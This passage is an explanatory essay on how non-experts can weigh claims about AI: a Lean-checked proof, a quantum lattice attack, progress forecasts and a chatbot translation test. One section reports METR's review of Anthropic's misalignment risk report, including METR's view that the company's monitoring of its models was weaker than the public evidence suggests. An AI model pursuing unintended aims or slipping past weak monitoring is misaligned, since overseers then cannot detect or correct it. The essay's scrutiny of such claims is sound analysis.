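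Earlier announcements about the invariant subspace problem would have given an outsider good reason to be wary. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in January 2013. Somebody found a gap within days, and they withdrew it. In 2023, Per Enflo also argued for the opposite answer. He had already solved two other problems that had been open for more than 40 years, according to The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* A novice who relied on his track record would have taken his paper seriously and been misled.

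Claude's proof came with better evidence than anyone's reputation, because Anthropic also published it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, regardless of how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this theorem answers the original question. For example, Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a formal statement written before Claude solved the problem, requires the space to have at least two dimensions. Leaving out this one condition would let someone "solve" the problem with a line, because a line contains no smaller subspace except a single point. Lean would accept the solution as a valid proof of a trivial theorem.

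A less obvious mistake would have been to state the theorem for Banach spaces, a larger family that includes Hilbert spaces. Enflo and Charles Read had already settled that version in the 1980s.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, looked for such mistakes. It traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert space. It also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the theorem false, and found that Lean then rejected the proof. The code is public, so anyone with the right software can repeat the checks without having to know or trust the people behind the audit.

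The checking software can also have faults. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Mathematicians guard against this by running several checkers written by different people, since an accidental error that gets past one is unlikely to get past the others. This protects less well against someone trying to cheat. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes a Lean developer's account of a false proof that got past both the official kernel and an outside checker by exploiting an unrelated bug in each.

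Developers had fixed both bugs before Claude's proof appeared. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof with a later version of Lean, and three checkers accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. A mathematician reading a proof and a computer checking it tend to miss different errors, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second run of the same program.

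An expert can estimate how likely such a claim is to be true before the checks are finished. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude's help. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard gave the proof a 98 to 99% chance of being correct. Maynard said it still had to be confirmed that the theorem proved was really the Riemann hypothesis.

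According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the statement already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, although the proof has about 17 million lines and no human yet fully understands it. People can therefore be sure that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why.

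An outsider can likewise be practically certain that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, but she should be less certain about what the proof shows about Claude. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but not how somebody found it. According to the paper, an internal research model found the proof on November 14, nine days after reading a construction from a related OpenAI result, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and helped improve the text. An outsider has to rely on Anthropic for this whole account, and Anthropic benefits if people are impressed.

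A reader also can't infer a success rate from one solved problem, because the proof would be the same whether the model had attempted three famous problems or three hundred. If she concludes that her own chatbot's proofs no longer need checking, she is applying her impression of one model to another, much as participants applied their impression from one task to another.

### An attack that nobody can run

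The second claim concerns encryption. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. One paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods. Anthropic said this posed no practical threat to systems in use.

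The two statements can both be true, because an asymptotically faster method is only guaranteed to be faster when the problem is large enough. In an invented example, an old method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes a billion times n². At size 20, the new method is about 380,000 times slower. It overtakes the old one at size 41, and at size 60 it is about 320,000 times faster. If everyone's encryption used size 20, the new method would be an important discovery but wouldn't endanger anyone.

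The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that breaking today's encryption with this attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives a similar figure, but for the number of quantum bits the computer would need. A reader who can't tell which report is right can still see that neither requirement could be met.

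Most people can't follow the papers, so they have to rely on people who have checked them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Researchers at the internet company Cloudflare published their own analysis on December 1, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that they also found the attack would need hardware far beyond anything that exists. On December 3, NIST, the American agency that issued both standards, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

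These opinions are not all independent. Three researchers who had reviewed the main paper told NPR anonymously that the attack was impractical. Anthropic had shown the findings to several members of the review group in advance, so some of the three may belong to that group, and a reader could count the same people twice. NIST has a stake in its own standards, although it would look even worse if it defended them and somebody then broke them. NPR discloses that Anthropic supports it financially.

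The agreement is still strong evidence, because cryptographers build their reputations by breaking cryptographic systems. Anyone who showed that the attack worked at the sizes used in practice would become famous.

None of these reviewers could check everything. Nobody can run the attack because the computer it needs doesn't exist, as Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, points out in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anthropic also said it had tested whether the attack could be extended to threaten widely used systems and found that it could not. Outsiders can look for an extension themselves, but they can't check how thoroughly Anthropic tested for one.

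It helps to consider the present and the future separately. An outsider can be very confident that this attack does not break ML-KEM now. She should be less confident that nobody will find a better one, because the review group expects improvements soon and Anthropic says the result lowered its own long-term confidence in this type of lattice. She might judge that there is a 1% chance that somebody will publish a practical way to break ML-KEM by the end of 2027. The new method currently needs far more computation than the best older attacks on the standards, so she should raise her estimate substantially if a later version beats them.

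Many people had made up their minds before there was anything to assess. The day before the release, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website, and speculation spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks. Others dismissed the news just as quickly. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from the chief executive of a cryptocurrency firm, who used the word both before and after the papers came out. Most people would have lost nothing by suspending judgment that weekend, because a bank customer could do nothing useful about the rumour.

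### A risk that the developer calls low

Anthropic's third claim was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The claim has no mathematical proof that readers could check, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

METR published an assessment of this claim in October, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

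A reassuring report is weak evidence if it would probably have been reassuring even if the risk were high, as with ChatGPT's reassurances to Allan Brooks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's methods would give a reassuring result 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result should then raise her confidence only to 93%.

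METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, which could have supported a longer-lasting conclusion. The risk therefore needs to be reassessed as models become more capable. Anyone who remembers METR's conclusion but forgets its reason could go on believing that the risk is low after more capable models have replaced the ones METR considered.

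METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider will never see these examples, but she can learn from METR's reaction. When a reviewer who has seen more than the public is less reassured as a result, everyone else should be less reassured too. METR's reaction may affect her confidence more than anything in the public report.

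METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see such material, which could give it a reason to be polite. That makes its criticism more believable and its agreement slightly less so.

The claim is also hard to test against events. A year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%. An outsider can do better by asking about something she can observe, such as whether METR will still rate the risk as low in its next review, and whether it will give more credit to safeguards.

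### How fast is AI improving?

No check can yet settle how fast AI will improve. Two publications of November 10, 2026 give a reader very different impressions.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

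On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the speed of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

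The two publications disagree partly because they address different questions. AI could beat experts at nearly everything by 2028, and hospitals, courts and schools could still take another 20 years to reorganise around it. Both publications would then have been largely right. A reader deciding which to believe therefore needs to choose one question first, such as whether AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

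The AI Futures Project's range has a midpoint of 50%. Kapoor and colleagues' argument about open-ended tasks suggests a lower number, which the reader might put at 5%. If she gives each view an even chance of being the right one to use, she should believe the average, 27.5%.

She can then decide what would change her mind. Estimates of how much AI speeds up a lab are more convincing when they are based on measured output rather than researchers' impressions, since the developers in METR's study were so wrong about their own speed. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a randomised trial in a leading lab by mid-2027 would show AI at least doubling the speed of research if the AI Futures Project's view is right, and a 30% chance if the other view is right.

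| Result of the trial | Weight on the faster view | Weight on the slower view | Chance that AI beats top experts before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 50% | 27.5% |
| AI at least doubles the speed of research | 73% | 27% | 38% |
| It doesn't | 22% | 78% | 15% |

The calculation changes only how much she trusts the 50% and the 5%, not the figures themselves. The inputs are guesses, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. But she now knows roughly how much a piece of news should change her estimate. If she reads about such a trial and her estimate jumps from 27.5% to 90%, she is either overreacting or had better evidence for the faster view than she realised.

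Another famous theorem proved by AI should hardly change her belief. It would fit both views, because Kapoor and colleagues already expect AI to do well where answers can be checked. Strong results on long projects with no answer key would be more informative, though people would first have to agree on how to judge them.

### A procedure, and the evidence for each step

The man with the Portuguese letters can approach his question in much the same way. Nobody seems to have tested the following steps together, and some have much better support than others.

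Someone judging what an AI system can do should start by stating the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "At most one of the next twenty letters will have an error in a drug, a dose or a date" would be false if two letters had such errors, whereas almost any mistake is compatible with "The chatbot is good at translating medical letters". The support for this step is mainly reasoning, although forecasting tournaments depend on it because organisers can't score a prediction that no event would contradict.

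Next he should find out how old the evidence is and which version of the system it concerns. If his sister tried a chatbot in 2024 and found its Portuguese poor, she tried a different system from today's. METR's two experiments show how quickly a careful measurement can go out of date. No one has shown that checking these details leads to more accurate beliefs, but it takes a minute and is hard to argue against.

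He then needs to know who has checked the claim and who couldn't have. A developer's test may cover news articles but not handwritten notes from a clinic. The neighbour speaks Portuguese but may not know the names of the drugs. His best check is to give the chatbot twenty old letters that a medical translator has already translated, and compare the two translations. This step, a form of ground-truth feedback, has the strongest experimental support, including the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

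If he asks a second chatbot to check the first, he should consider whether the two are likely to make the same mistakes. Goldman's formula and the quiz tournament results both support this. A chatbot's stated confidence can't replace such a check unless he knows how often the chatbot is right at that level of confidence.

Suppose the chatbot gets 19 of the 20 old letters right. Starting from a flat prior (one imaginary success and one imaginary failure), he should expect it to get about 91% (20/22) of similar letters right. His claim allowed at most one bad letter in the next twenty, and the chance of that is only about 52% after allowing for the uncertainty that a test of this size leaves. Without a number, he might well have concluded that the chatbot had passed.

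There is good evidence that people can learn to give better probabilities. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year forecasting tournament in which less than an hour of training made people's forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate. The training covered several skills, so we can't tell which of them helped, and the questions were about world politics, not AI.

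Finally, he should decide when to revisit his number. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that the most accurate forecasters in the same series of tournaments revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. This is only a correlation, and diligence may explain both the accuracy and the frequent revisions. But people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues moved half as far as they should have even when they saw the AI's results every round, so someone who waits until he happens to feel differently will probably wait too long. The man could plan to do this after the next ten letters, if he can get someone qualified to check them, and whenever the developer replaces the model, because his twenty letters tested the old one.
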